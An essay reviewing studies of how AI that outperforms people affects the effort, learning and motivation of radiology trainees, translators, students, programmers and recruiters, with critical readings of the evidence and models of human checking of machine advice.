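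All these doctors were using AI, so even a perfect measure of their effort would not show how they responded to knowing that a machine outperformed them. The experienced Norwegian doctors had little reason to believe the software was better than they were, since they found no more polyps with it than without it.

Surveys and interviews of people in radiology mostly record attitudes rather than effort. Obaid-Ul Hashmi and colleagues found that UK radiology trainees were mostly positive about AI and that almost all wanted to learn about it during training. Only one respondent's training program had introduced such teaching, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology trainees welcome more involvement with AI*. This interest is a good sign, but trainees could be enthusiastic about AI and still put less effort into reading scans without it.

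In *Understanding Factors Motivating Trainees to Pursue a Career in Radiology* (2026), students, residents and faculty said they were drawn to the field by the "detective work" of diagnosis, its importance to patients, predictable hours and an interest in new technology. AI could spoil the detective work for some trainees and make the job more interesting for those who like new technology. The radiologists were overwhelmingly optimistic about AI, but they had chosen the field and stayed in it.

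Even if trainees were learning less, AI might not be the reason. About 83 percent of UK radiology department heads worry that staff shortages are harming training because consultants have less time to teach. A trainee who gets little feedback may stop reviewing old scans whether or not she thinks a machine will replace her.

Hospitals could test quite cheaply how knowing that software outperforms radiologists affects trainees. They could show a random half of their trainees how the software's accuracy compares with that of qualified radiologists, and tell the other half only how to use it. Over the following months, they could count how many practice scans each trainee opened and how long they spent on them, then test everyone without AI. One department would have too few trainees for a clear answer, but a study across departments could draw on the UK's 2,137 trainees.

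## Translators whose work becomes correcting the machine

Many translators already work with a machine that outperforms them, whereas radiology students mostly expect to in the future. Translators who do more post-editing, which means correcting a machine's draft, are less satisfied with their working lives. Low pay and loss of control explain this at least as well as the machine's superiority does.

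### A different job

A translator who starts from scratch works out what the original means and then chooses the words. A post-editor compares a machine-translated draft with the original and corrects the mistakes. Checking replaces most of the writing, which is the part of the job many translators enjoy.

Agencies usually pay by the word, and they often pay less per word for post-editing because it should take less time. Suppose a translator earns £40 an hour by translating 400 words at 10 pence each. At 5 pence a word for post-editing, she must correct 800 words an hour to earn the same. A better machine draft lets her work faster, but the agency can then cut the rate again. Payment by the word also gives her little financial reason to search for one more error, unless she expects the client to find it.

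Post-editors may also have less say over how they work. Jiménez Crespo (2024), in *Exploring professional translators' attitudes towards control and autonomy in the human-centred AI*, surveyed 50 professional translators in the United States. The translators said they had a lot of control over their tools but expected to have less as AI spread. They blamed technology companies, agencies and clients for this expected loss, rather than the software.

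For many of these translators, autonomy meant being able to switch a tool off, change any sentence in the final text, or refuse a job that required a particular program. When surveyed about what AI might take from them, they most often mentioned creativity, followed by the chance to write the first draft. The sample was small, and the translators had volunteered, so they may have held stronger views than most.

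### How machines compare with professionals

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a large annual comparison of translation systems. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) had translators mark the errors in each translation and, for most language pairs, score it from 0 to 100. They also commissioned professional translations of the same texts for 15 language pairs.

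The professionals ranked first, alone or tied, in only six of the 15 language pairs: English into Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic, Japanese and Korean, and Japanese into Chinese. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system overall, matched or beat them in ten. The table shows eight of the pairs.

| Language pair | Professional translation | Best machine | Machine's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | −9.9 |
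| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | −4.3 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | −1.5 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 2.3 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | 2.8 |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | 3.0 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | 6.3 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 12.9 |

The machines' lead may be partly due to the quality of the human translations. These came from several agencies, and Kocmi and colleagues point out that they may not have gone through the checks that a published novel or a sworn legal translation would. The evaluators' tastes may also have contributed to the lead.

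Machines had the most trouble with speech, probably because they worked from automatic transcripts with mistakes in them. They did best on fiction. From English into Russian, for example, the best score was 94.8 for fiction and 77.0 for speech. But the English fiction was two chapters of one amateur story, and evaluators looking for errors may give a high score to a translation that is correct but flat.

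Evaluations are also relying less on translations written from scratch as the standard of comparison. WMT (2026) encouraged the people preparing its reference translations to post-edit machine output, and planned to have no human reference for many language pairs.

Machines still make some mistakes that a competent translator would not. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 examples in 109 languages. For each example, at least eight of ten machine translations had to be wrong, and a person had to supply a correct one. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record" into Czech with a word for female nurses, although the men's record implies that the nurses are men.

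The collection contains only failures, so it can't show how common they are, and newer models may avoid some of them. But a translator from English into Russian can be right that a machine usually does better and still catch one of its errors. A translator into Icelandic who believed in 2025 that a machine did better was wrong.

### What translators say about their work

Sakamoto (2026), in *Translator Work-Related Quality of Life report published*, describes a 2024 survey of members of the Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI), a British professional association. It received 381 valid responses. Members who did more post-editing gave lower ratings for seven aspects of their working lives:

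- how well the job suited them
- their engagement with the agencies and clients that provided work
- control at work
- their professional network
- general wellbeing
- overall satisfaction with their work as translators
- the fairness of their pay

They gave higher ratings for engagement with post-editing and enjoyment of it. Perhaps people come to like post-editing with practice, but those who already like it may accept more of it. The cause of the seven lower ratings is similarly uncertain. A translator who has lost her best clients may be unhappy for that reason, and take on post-editing because nothing else is available.

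Sixty-six percent of respondents expected to stay in the profession for at least five years. More satisfied translators were more likely to expect this, but factors related to post-editing did not predict it. But some wrote that they were seriously thinking of leaving because AI had left them with too little work.

The members' overall quality of working life was moderately high, and better than that of UK academic staff on most measures. Their lowest ratings, all below the neutral point, were for control, career success and the usefulness of machine translation.

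Freelancers gave a bleaker account of their pay. For *Love's labour's found?*, Penet, Walker and Lambert (2026) surveyed 216 freelance translators in the UK in October 2023. Their median profit, adjusted to a full-time week, was £28,125 a year. That was less than the £29,500 median salary for people without a degree, though 93 percent of the translators had a degree. About 57 percent were dissatisfied with their income, 82 percent had little or no power to negotiate higher rates, and 72 percent said working conditions had got worse.

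Even so, 69 percent found the work fulfilling. Penet and colleagues worry that this enjoyment hides how bad conditions have become. The finding also suggests that intrinsic motivation can persist despite poor pay and a capable machine, at least among those who stay. The survey could not reach people who had already left, and it probably included too few young translators, since the average respondent was 50.

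### Whether a translator's view of the machine affects the work

To test whether feelings about a job affect how well people do it, Daems and Macken (2020) misled professional translators about whether a draft came from a person or a machine. Li and Daems (2025) report in *Does the perceived source of a translation (NMT vs. HT) impact student* that the translators made the most changes to a machine's draft, and improved it most, when they thought a person had written it.

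That may not be evidence that people check less carefully when they know they are correcting a machine, because the translators also did better with a human draft when they thought a machine had written it. If the machine label had made them careless, it should have made those revisions worse.

Li and Daems ran a similar study with 16 master's students in China, but let them guess who or what had produced each draft. Each student revised English translations of two four-sentence Chinese passages, one from a news text and one from a literary essay. An undergraduate had translated one, and the translation program DeepL the other. Every draft contained eight errors, with a total weight of 14 because critical errors counted double.

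A student's score was the total weight of the errors they corrected, minus the weight of any they introduced, divided by 14. For the essay, students averaged 0.30 when correcting the machine's draft and 0.01 when correcting the human one. This difference is too large to attribute to chance, but the machine's draft had twice as many errors of meaning, which are easier to notice. For the news text, the averages were 0.21 and 0.12, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

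The students' guesses about who wrote each draft are more relevant to how people work when they know a machine outperforms them. Of the eight students who revised the human news draft, the four who attributed it to a person averaged 0.20 and the four who attributed it to a machine averaged 0.04. Perhaps the second group trusted the machine and checked less. But each group had only four students, and those who read more closely may have both guessed and revised better. The machine's drafts are even less informative, because only one student attributed the news draft to a person and only two did so with the essay.

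Briva-Iglesias and O'Brien (2024), in *Pre-task perceptions of MT influence quality and productivity*, studied 11 professionals who translate legal texts from English into Spanish. The translators first reported how much they trusted post-editing and whether they saw machine translation as a threat to the profession. Each then spent 13 sessions of 45 minutes correcting machine translations of contracts. A reviewer scored the results for accuracy and fluency.

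The table shows how strongly each opinion correlated with each outcome. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Translator's opinion | Accuracy of meaning | Fluency | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees machine translation as a threat | −0.58 | −0.37 | −0.33 |
| Trusts post-editing | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likes post-editing | −0.31 | −0.21 | 0.43 |

Translators who felt threatened worked more slowly and produced worse translations. All the translators earned €20 an hour, so differences in pay during the study can't explain this. The result is consistent with fear of the machine reducing effort, but a positive attitude did not always go with better work, since translators who liked post-editing were faster but less accurate.

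The evidence is also weaker than the reported p-values suggest. They appear to have been calculated as if the 143 translations were independent, although only 11 people produced them. With 11 people, this kind of correlation has to reach about 0.49 to pass the usual test of significance, so only the two figures of 0.58 would pass. Briva-Iglesias and O'Brien also compared five opinions and experiences with three outcomes, which makes it more likely that at least one strong correlation arose by chance.

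Lower ability could also have caused the fear, since a weaker translator has more reason to feel threatened by a program that translates as well as she does. The study did not measure how well anyone translated without the machine. A translator can also see a threat to the profession without believing the machine is better, because she may think it is worse and still expect agencies to use it to cut her pay.

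### Separating the machine from pay and control

The freelancers in Penet and colleagues' survey rarely blamed technology directly for their low income. Of 71 negative comments about income, 33 mentioned a shrinking market or less work, 15 mentioned agencies' practices and pressure on prices, and 14 mentioned clients undervaluing translation. Only five answers to the question about income mentioned technology explicitly.

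Machine translation may be one reason the market is shrinking. One freelancer reported having "seen my workload plummet" over five years and blamed machine translation directly. If clients stop sending work because a program is good enough, the lost income can lower a translator's motivation even if she never compares her work with the program's. It is harder to tell whether knowing that the machine is better would discourage her if her pay and control stayed the same.

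The ITI survey gives some reason to doubt that translators' main problem is knowing that a machine outperforms them. ITI members rated the usefulness of machine translation below neutral, and people who doubt that a machine is useful are unlikely to be discouraged by its superiority. One of the freelancers complained about poor machine output, saying that agencies paid specialists "only to clean up messes after a machine has done its job". But both surveys took place before the 2025 comparison, and translators may think more highly of machines now.

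Pay and control don't explain everything either. Freelancers who feared that post-editing would take over expected to lose creativity, which better pay would not restore. Correcting drafts can be dull whether the machine is better or worse than the translator. If dullness is the main cause, a translator might be happy to compete with an excellent machine but hate correcting a mediocre one.

Comparing languages could help separate these explanations. If the machine's superiority discourages people, translators into Russian, which machines handle better, should have lost more motivation than translators into Icelandic with the same pay and the same freedom to choose their tools. If pay and control matter more, motivation should depend on rates and agencies' rules, however good the machine is in that language.

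To test this, researchers would need to follow the same translators for several years and record each one's rates, workload, share of post-editing, freedom to refuse it, and opinion of how good the machine is. Salaried translators would make a useful comparison, because their pay doesn't automatically fall when machines improve.

In an experiment, researchers could hire translators for a series of jobs and vary both the rate per word and whether the translator may discard the machine's draft and start again. They could also show a random half of the translators a blind comparison in which a machine beat professionals in their own language pair. They would measure the errors left in each text, the time spent and whether the translator accepted another job. Each translator could work at several rates, but only some should see the comparison, because they can't forget it afterward.

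### Who still wants to learn

People can also respond to a better machine by choosing not to become translators. Of the freelancers surveyed, 48 percent said they were unlikely to recommend translation as a career, while 26.5 percent said they were likely to. One said they would have recommended it "wholeheartedly" until about five years earlier. Such advice could discourage students, much as forecasts about AI worried some medical students. The survey can't show whether anyone followed it.

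Enrolments on translation degrees would be more direct evidence, but they could fall because of higher fees, visa rules or a longer decline in language study. In the United States, college enrolments in foreign languages peaked in 2009, seven years before Google Translate adopted the neural methods that greatly improved it. Steady enrolments could also mislead, if degrees survive by teaching students to post-edit. Comparing applications across languages would be more informative, especially if applications fell first for the languages that machines translate best.

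People who do enter the profession may expect post-editing to be part of the job. In the ITI survey, members who were willing to post-edit tended to have a translation degree and less than ten years' experience. Newer translators may mind post-editing less because they never got used to writing every first draft. They may also have fewer clients, which would make the work harder to refuse.

People can be willing to correct a machine without being good at it. Even with the drafts they handled best, Li and Daems's students reduced the total weight of the errors by less than a third, counting the errors they added. Li and Daems argue that translation courses should teach both revision and post-editing.

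Li and Daems did not measure self-efficacy, and neither did Briva-Iglesias and O'Brien. Future studies should ask trainees separately how confident they are in translating and in checking, because a good machine could affect the two differently. A trainee may accept that she will never translate a contract as quickly as a program, yet grow more confident that she can find its mistakes.

The effect of machine translation on language learning probably depends on why someone wants to learn. A program that translates menus and emails removes some practical reasons for studying a language, but it does less to replace the pleasure of talking to a partner's family or reading a favourite poet in the original. The same programs can explain grammar and provide endless practice, so they could discourage some learners and help others. A large fall in language learning would eventually affect post-editing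 too, because people can't reliably check a translation unless they know both languages.

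## Giving up sooner after a machine has helped

Students and programmers often use a machine for some tasks and then have to work without it, for example in an exam. In several experiments, people who had just lost a machine's help did worse than people who had never had it, and in some of these experiments they also gave up sooner.

People may give up sooner because they have used a machine or because they know it outperforms them. These causes are hard to separate, since heavy use might also convince people that their own effort is pointless.

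### Working on after the assistant disappears

Liu and colleagues ran three online experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, some people had an AI assistant for twelve fraction problems and then lost it for the last three. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so people using it could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Everyone could skip any problem. The second experiment repeated the first with a better design, and the third used reading questions. The table shows how people did on the last three problems of each experiment.

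| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after having AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after having AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Second, fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Third, reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gaps in the first experiment are probably too large, because Liu and colleagues excluded many more of the people who worked alone than of those who had the assistant. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, to remove people who couldn't do fractions, but such people could still pass by copying the assistant's answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone (26 percent) and only 6 of the 191 who had the assistant (3 percent).

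This difference could explain the whole result. If both groups began with the same share of weak participants, about 44 of the 185 people left in the AI group would have failed the test had they worked alone. If those 44 solved none of the last three problems and the other 141 did as well as the comparison group, the AI group would average 56 percent, almost exactly what Liu and colleagues found. The 44 would also account for the extra skipping if they skipped about half of the problems.

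In the second experiment, everyone tried three easy problems before anyone had the assistant, and Liu and colleagues excluded people who got all three wrong. This time they lost 41 people from each group. The gap in solving shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, or 0.20 SD, but was still too large to attribute easily to chance. The gap in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

The reading experiment gives better evidence that people gave up sooner. Participants read two short texts and chose how one text's author would respond to the other. They answered five questions with or without the assistant, then three alone. Liu and colleagues counted an answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts that fast. Those who had lost the assistant solved fewer questions and skipped more, with a difference of 0.42 SD on each measure. Slightly more people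 dropped out of the AI group, but both differences remained when the researchers removed its two lowest scorers to make the groups equal in size.

The average increase in skipping across the second and third experiments, with more weight on the more precise one, was about 0.17 SD. That is small, but it followed a session of about 15 minutes. Skipped problems counted as unsolved, but even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would account for only about half of the gap in solving. The rest came from people who tried and got the answer wrong.

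### Hints and answers

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used the assistant. The table compares their results on the last three problems with those of the comparison group.

| Use of the assistant | People | Solved | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not used | 37 | 89% | 7% |
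| Never had it | 277 | 77% | 7% |

Participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have been less willing to work from the start. Comparing them with those who asked for hints therefore doesn't establish that answers do harm and hints don't. The 37 people who ignored the assistant show how misleading such a comparison can be. They worked alone, just as the comparison group did, yet they solved many more of the last three problems. The assistant is unlikely to have caused this difference. They were probably more able or more determined, although they had done only about as well as the comparison group on the three easy problems at the start.

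*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at a large Turkish high school that assigned hints and answers at random, as a fair comparison requires. According to PsyPost, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. One group used textbooks and notes, another had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had a tutor version that gave hints without revealing the answer.

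Students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than those with textbooks, but scored 17 percent worse on a later test taken without the chatbot. Students with the tutor version solved 127 percent more practice problems but, KQED reports, did no better or worse on the test than the textbook group.

Because students didn't choose their version, the harm can't be due to lazier students asking for answers. The design of the chatbot made the difference. But teachers had helped write the tutor version's hints, which may be part of why it worked better. The result also concerns learning, not persistence, so students who get hints might learn as much as others and still give up sooner when the hints stop.

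Hints can help people learn, even though users of the tutor version gained little from their extra practice. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people to work on mathematics problems with no hints, hints written by human tutors or hints written by ChatGPT. People given ChatGPT's hints learned more than those given none, and their gains did not differ detectably from those of people given the tutors' hints.

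Adults can also learn less of a skill for their work when a machine helps them. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to write two pieces of code using Trio, a set of programming tools that none of them knew. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. This group averaged 50 percent on a quiz straight afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others, a difference of 0.74 SD. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could be due to chance. Some engineers spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

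The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. Engineers without the assistant had made more errors while working, and Shen and Tamkin think these engineers learned by fixing their mistakes. This is worrying for overseers, who need to recognise faulty code they did not write.

*How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a summary by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbot, describes six ways that the engineers who had the assistant used it. The twelve who relied on it to write or repair their code averaged below 40 percent. Another twelve asked it to explain the code or the ideas behind it, and averaged at least 65 percent, close to those who had worked alone. Seven of these asked only about ideas and wrote the code themselves, and they were faster than every other group except the four who delegated everything.

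These groups are tiny and the engineers sorted themselves into them, so the summary is right not to claim that asking for explanations caused the higher scores. The instructions may also have encouraged delegation, because Shen and Tamkin urged participants to work as quickly as possible, although participants knew a quiz would follow. An engineer with a month to learn Trio might use the same assistant differently.

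AI can also leave people better at working without it. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Students allowed to use AI scored 0.27 SD higher on a test they took without it immediately afterwards. They were also more likely to cheat on that test, but the researchers estimate that cheating explains at most about a third of the gain. They were still 0.27 SD ahead on a new test a week later.

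These students may have gained where the Turkish ones lost because most of them asked the chatbot to explain something, and fewer had it draft text. They studied for as long as the others, but spent more of the time reading and less writing. Each correct answer also earned them a ticket in a lottery with $100 prizes, so they had a reason to learn. The Turkish students were practicing by solving problems, and they missed that practice when the chatbot solved the problems for them.

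Contractor and Reyes also pooled estimates from 13 randomised experiments, including the Turkish one, and found an average gain in learning of 0.18 SD. Losses tended to occur where AI could do the practice for the learner. On this evidence, people often become worse at working alone when they let AI do the part of the task that teaches them, but using AI doesn't generally have that effect.

### Three reasons for giving up

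Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get answers in seconds come to expect that speed, so a fraction problem that takes two minutes by hand feels slower and harder than it would have before. They add that people who never work without the machine's help don't find out what they can do, so they have less reason to believe persisting will help.

People may also give up because they have had less practice. Someone who copied twelve answers is worse at fractions than someone who worked them out, and it makes sense to skip a problem that one can't do. Or people may have seen the assistant solve every problem instantly and decided there is no point in trying themselves. In the basic model of effort, instant answers raise the burden of effort, lost practice makes effort less likely to succeed, and a sense of pointlessness lowers the benefit. Of these three explanations, only the sense of pointlessness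 depends on people knowing that the machine is better than they are.

Much of the drop in correct answers on fractions probably came from having had less practice. In both fraction experiments, the first of the last three problems repeated one that participants had already been given. The comparison group had worked on it by hand and seen the solution if they got it wrong, while many in the AI group had copied the answer.

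This explanation is weaker for the reading experiment. Answering five questions can help people learn how such questions work, but it can't improve an adult's reading much. The questions were also multiple choice, so anyone unsure of the answer could still have guessed.

Another set of experiments suggests that lost practice is less important for motivation. In a 2025 Harvard Business Review article, reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership as *Research*, Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and their colleagues describe four studies with more than 3,500 people. Participants did office tasks such as drafting an email or brainstorming ideas. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and did the second unaided, while others did both unaided, according to Fortune (2025).

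When people who had used ChatGPT switched to a different task without it, their intrinsic motivation fell by 11 percent on average and their boredom rose by 20 percent. Both stayed fairly steady among people who had never used it. Missing practice on the first task is unlikely to explain the boredom, since the second task was different. People also no longer felt that a machine was in charge, because their sense of control recovered as soon as they worked alone.

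Suqing Wu and colleagues think that AI takes over the most stimulating part of a task and that the contrast makes solo work dull. Liu and colleagues say something similar about instant answers. But interest could also fall between two tasks because working with ChatGPT was unusually interesting, even if it didn't make the second task any duller. Contractor and Reyes's students rated learning as 13 percent more enjoyable when they could use AI. The office studies also measured feelings, and people can be bored by a task and still do it properly.

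The evidence that people give up because effort seems pointless is weaker. People in Liu and colleagues' comparison group presumably also knew that a chatbot, or a calculator, could do fractions. The main difference between the groups was that one had just used a chatbot, although seeing it work may have made its superiority harder to ignore. Conlon and Schwardmann's game designers had also just seen an AI outperform them, and they were as willing as before to design another game, though they could earn a bonus for it.

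Participants in Liu and colleagues' study got the same fee however many problems they solved, so they could skip problems and finish sooner without losing pay. A slight loss of interest is enough to make someone skip under those conditions. The same people might persist in an exam or a job where the answer mattered to them. But a lot of learning is also unpaid and optional, and a slight loss of interest could matter a lot there.

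Two more groups could help separate the three reasons. One would solve each problem by hand and then watch the assistant solve it in a second, so they would stay in practice but see that the machine was better. If this group skipped more of the last problems than people who never saw the assistant, the likely reason would be that effort felt pointless. The other group would get full answers from the assistant after a minute's wait. If this group skipped fewer problems than people who got answers at once, that would support the idea that people come to expect speed. Paying half of each group for correct answers would show how large these effects are when people have something to gain.

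Researchers also need to find out how long the effect lasts. Liu and colleagues tested people moments after removing the assistant, when some may just have been annoyed to lose it. In the later two experiments, the comparison group also lost a sidebar, but a far less useful one. If the effect wears off after ten more problems, it is a minor nuisance. The fall in polyp detection among the Polish doctors, if AI caused it, might be a longer-lasting version of the same effect.

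### What programming students say

Tran and colleagues interviewed 13 engineering students. Some of the reasons the students gave match lost practice and others match pointlessness, and the two kinds often came from different students. The students' course allowed some uses of AI and provided its own assistant, though most of them also used tools such as ChatGPT.

Several students who used AI sparingly still found its abilities discouraging. One, who called coding exciting, said it was "kind of demoralizing" to spend so long on something that "an AI could do" in three seconds. Another found it "super gratifying" to succeed after a long struggle, but called AI's effect "really demotivating". Neither had relied much on AI, so their discouragement came from knowing what it could do. Both kept doing their own assignments. One told herself that the point was to learn, and the other believed his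 work was better than that of classmates who used AI.

One first-time programmer, among the students who relied more heavily on AI, often pasted errors into ChatGPT and used the code it returned. This student expected to "probably fail the class" without it and wondered, "Do I know this, or is it just AI doing it for me?" Five of the 13 students described confidence that seemed to depend on having AI available. One of them rated his skills at eight with AI and six without it.

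Classmates' use of AI also influenced students. One student, complaining that others used AI to get higher grades for less work, asked "why put in this much effort?" This complaint is more about unfair competition than about the machine's ability, and a teacher could address it by checking how students reach their answers. Another student said he would feel more pressure to use AI if 90 percent of the class did, but not if half did.

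Some of the same students found AI encouraging. Five said it spared them the frustration of being stuck, and one found programming "definitely more enjoyable" because he could ask what was wrong and get back to work. A student who did as little as possible for the course enjoyed using AI on his own projects. A few thought programming knowledge had become more valuable, since someone has to understand what the machine produces.

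Twelve of the 13 students wanted to learn through their own effort but also felt tempted to let AI do the work. Seven kept to limits they had set themselves, while five used AI more than they thought was good for their learning. Tran and colleagues found that the seven didn't care more about learning than the other five, but had practical rules, such as trying a problem properly before asking for help. Several of the seven had also programmed before, which may have made the rules easier to keep.

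One student's rule was that after using AI, you should be able to write the same code again without it. People who follow this rule get back some of the practice they lose by copying. They also find out what they can do alone, which Liu and colleagues think people stop learning when a machine always answers first.

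## Checking a machine that is usually right

Engineers who let an AI system write code, recruiters whose software rates job applicants, and radiologists whose software marks scans all have to decide how closely to check the machine's work. When the machine is usually right, most checks find nothing, and people may stop checking carefully. But people also overrule the machine when it is right. In several experiments, people working with a machine did worse than the machine would have done alone.

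### When a check is worth the trouble

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, models a recruiter who must decide whether a candidate is good or bad. A machine gives each candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1. Good candidates' scores have the density *a*·*s*^(*a*−1), and bad candidates' scores have the mirror image, *a*·(1−*s*)^(*a*−1), where *a* is the machine's precision. When *a* is 1, the score is useless because good and bad candidates are equally likely to get any given score. As *a* rises, good candidates tend to score closer to 1 and bad ones closer to 0.

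If half of all candidates are good, the chance that a candidate with score *s* is good is

*P* = *s*^(*a*−1) / [*s*^(*a*−1) + (1−*s*)^(*a*−1)].

With *a* = 2 this is simply *s*, so a score of 0.7 means a 70 percent chance.

A right decision is worth 1 to the recruiter. She can accept the machine's verdict or investigate, which takes effort *C* and, in this model, always reveals the truth. Investigating gives her 1 − *C* for certain, so it is worthwhile only when *P* lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. If *C* is 0.2, she checks candidates whose chance of being good is between 20 and 80 percent and accepts the machine's verdict on the rest.

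| Precision *a* | Machine alone is right | Cases she checks | Errors among unchecked cases | Recruiter and machine together are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 65% | 90% | 14% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 75% | 60% | 10% | 96.0% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 26% | 5% | 96.3% |
| 5 | 97% | 6% | 1% | 98.8% |

A better machine can therefore lead to worse decisions. All the errors occur in cases the recruiter doesn't check. When the machine's accuracy improves from 65 to 75 percent, she leaves four times as many cases unchecked, but the error rate among them falls only from 14 to 10 percent. Joint accuracy is lowest, at about 95.6 percent, when the machine alone is right about 80 percent of the time. Beyond that point, improvements reduce the error rate among unchecked cases faster than they increase the number of those cases.

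The recruiter gains from every improvement in the machine, because the effort she saves outweighs the accuracy she loses. After subtracting the effort of checking, her average payoff in the four rows is 0.81, 0.84, 0.91 and 0.98. Only someone who benefits from accurate decisions without having to do the checking, such as an employer or a patient, could prefer the weaker machine.

The dip in accuracy also depends on assuming that her checks are always right. Suppose instead that a check is right 90 percent of the time and costs 0.1, so that she still checks the same cases. Joint accuracy in the four rows is then 89.6, 90.0, 93.7 and 98.2 percent. With a useless machine she would check everything and be right 90 percent of the time, so the dip shrinks to about half a percentage point. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that imperfect checks would turn the U-shaped curve into a J. This matters here because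 someone who knows that a machine outperforms her can't assume that her check will be right.

Dell'Acqua also shows that, in his model, people who underrate the machine make better decisions because they check more. This result has the same weakness, because people with poor judgement can make worse decisions when they distrust a good machine.

### Recruiters with better and worse machines

To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview for a software job that required mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters received their usual hourly rate, $40.25 on average, and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

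He randomly gave each recruiter one of three machines or none, and told those with a machine that it was right about 75 percent, about 85 percent, or more than 99 percent of the time. They judged four applications alone and eight with the machine, and learned after each whether they had been right. They then judged the remaining 32 without feedback. The results cover those 32 applications and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

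The score in the last column combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. For recruiters with a machine, each figure for time, clicks and accuracy is the average for recruiters without one plus the machine's estimated effect.

| Machine's accuracy | Followed its advice | Seconds per application | Clicks to see information | Right decisions | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
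| No machine | – | 20.2 | 8.1 | 72.3% | 7.08 |
| About 75% | 53% | 30.2 | 8.7 | 75.4% | 7.37 |
| About 85% | 74% | 18.8 | 8.2 | 74.4% | 7.16 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 18.8 | 8.1 | 84.8% | 7.84 |

The evidence is thin for the study's best-known finding, that recruiters did better with the 75 percent machine than with the 85 percent one. The gap in right decisions was one percentage point, which could easily arise by chance (p-value about 0.5). The gap in the combined score was 0.21 points, with a p-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the adjustments.

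Summaries often make the result sound firmer than it is. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a 2026 article that still cites the 2022 working paper, calls the results "clear and striking". Recruiters with high-quality AI made slightly better decisions than those with none, though the difference was too small to be sure of. Yet Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* claims they made worse ones, in a passage quoted in *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins's 2024 critique of the study.

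The effect on time is much clearer. Recruiters spent about 11 seconds longer on each application with the 75 percent machine than with the 85 percent one. But those with the better machine took about as long as those with no machine, so there is little sign that it reduced their effort. The weaker machine made recruiters slower, whereas the model predicts that even a slightly useful machine should reduce checking. Perhaps they spent the extra time comparing its advice with their own opinion. Judging by their clicks, they looked up hardly any more information.

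Collins points out that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure. They described the better machine as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the weaker one as performing "well" and making "some". Recruiters may have reacted to the wording rather than the numbers. If so, an employer could keep the better machine and describe it more cautiously.

Collins also makes a more damaging objection, that recruiters with the 85 percent machine would have done better to accept everything it recommended. They would then have been right about 85 percent of the time, but they managed only 74 percent. In every hundred answers, they must have changed about 11 more from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Even recruiters who knew their machine was almost never wrong overruled it 15 percent of the time. On this evidence, the recruiters' main problem was interfering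 too much, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's title.

Experience may have influenced how much recruiters interfered. The 72 percent who described themselves as experienced gained 3.1 percentage points in accuracy from the weakest machine, compared with 0.4 points for the others. With the near-perfect machine, they gained 10.9 points and the others 16.8. Dell'Acqua thinks experienced recruiters relied more on their own judgement, which helped when the machine was poor and hurt when it was excellent. This explanation is plausible, but the gap with the weakest machine is well within the margin of error, and the study wasn't large enough to confirm it.

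### Choosing a less reliable machine on purpose

If good machines make people careless, an organisation might do better with a worse machine. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, work out when this could be true. In their model, a machine finds the organisation's favourite project with probability *E*. A worker who puts in effort *e* finds their own favourite with probability *e*, and that project is worth a fraction α as much to the organisation as its own favourite.

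Suppose the machine has the final say. The worker's search then matters only when the machine finds nothing, so a better machine gives the worker less reason to search. In one version of the model, the best effort for the worker is 1 − *E*, and the organisation's expected gain is

*E* + α(1 − *E*)².

The worker's effort and the chance that it is needed both fall as *E* rises, which is why 1 − *E* appears squared. If α is 0.8, the organisation gets 0.80 with no machine and only 0.69 with one that succeeds 37.5 percent of the time. The machine has to succeed more than 75 percent of the time to be better than no machine.

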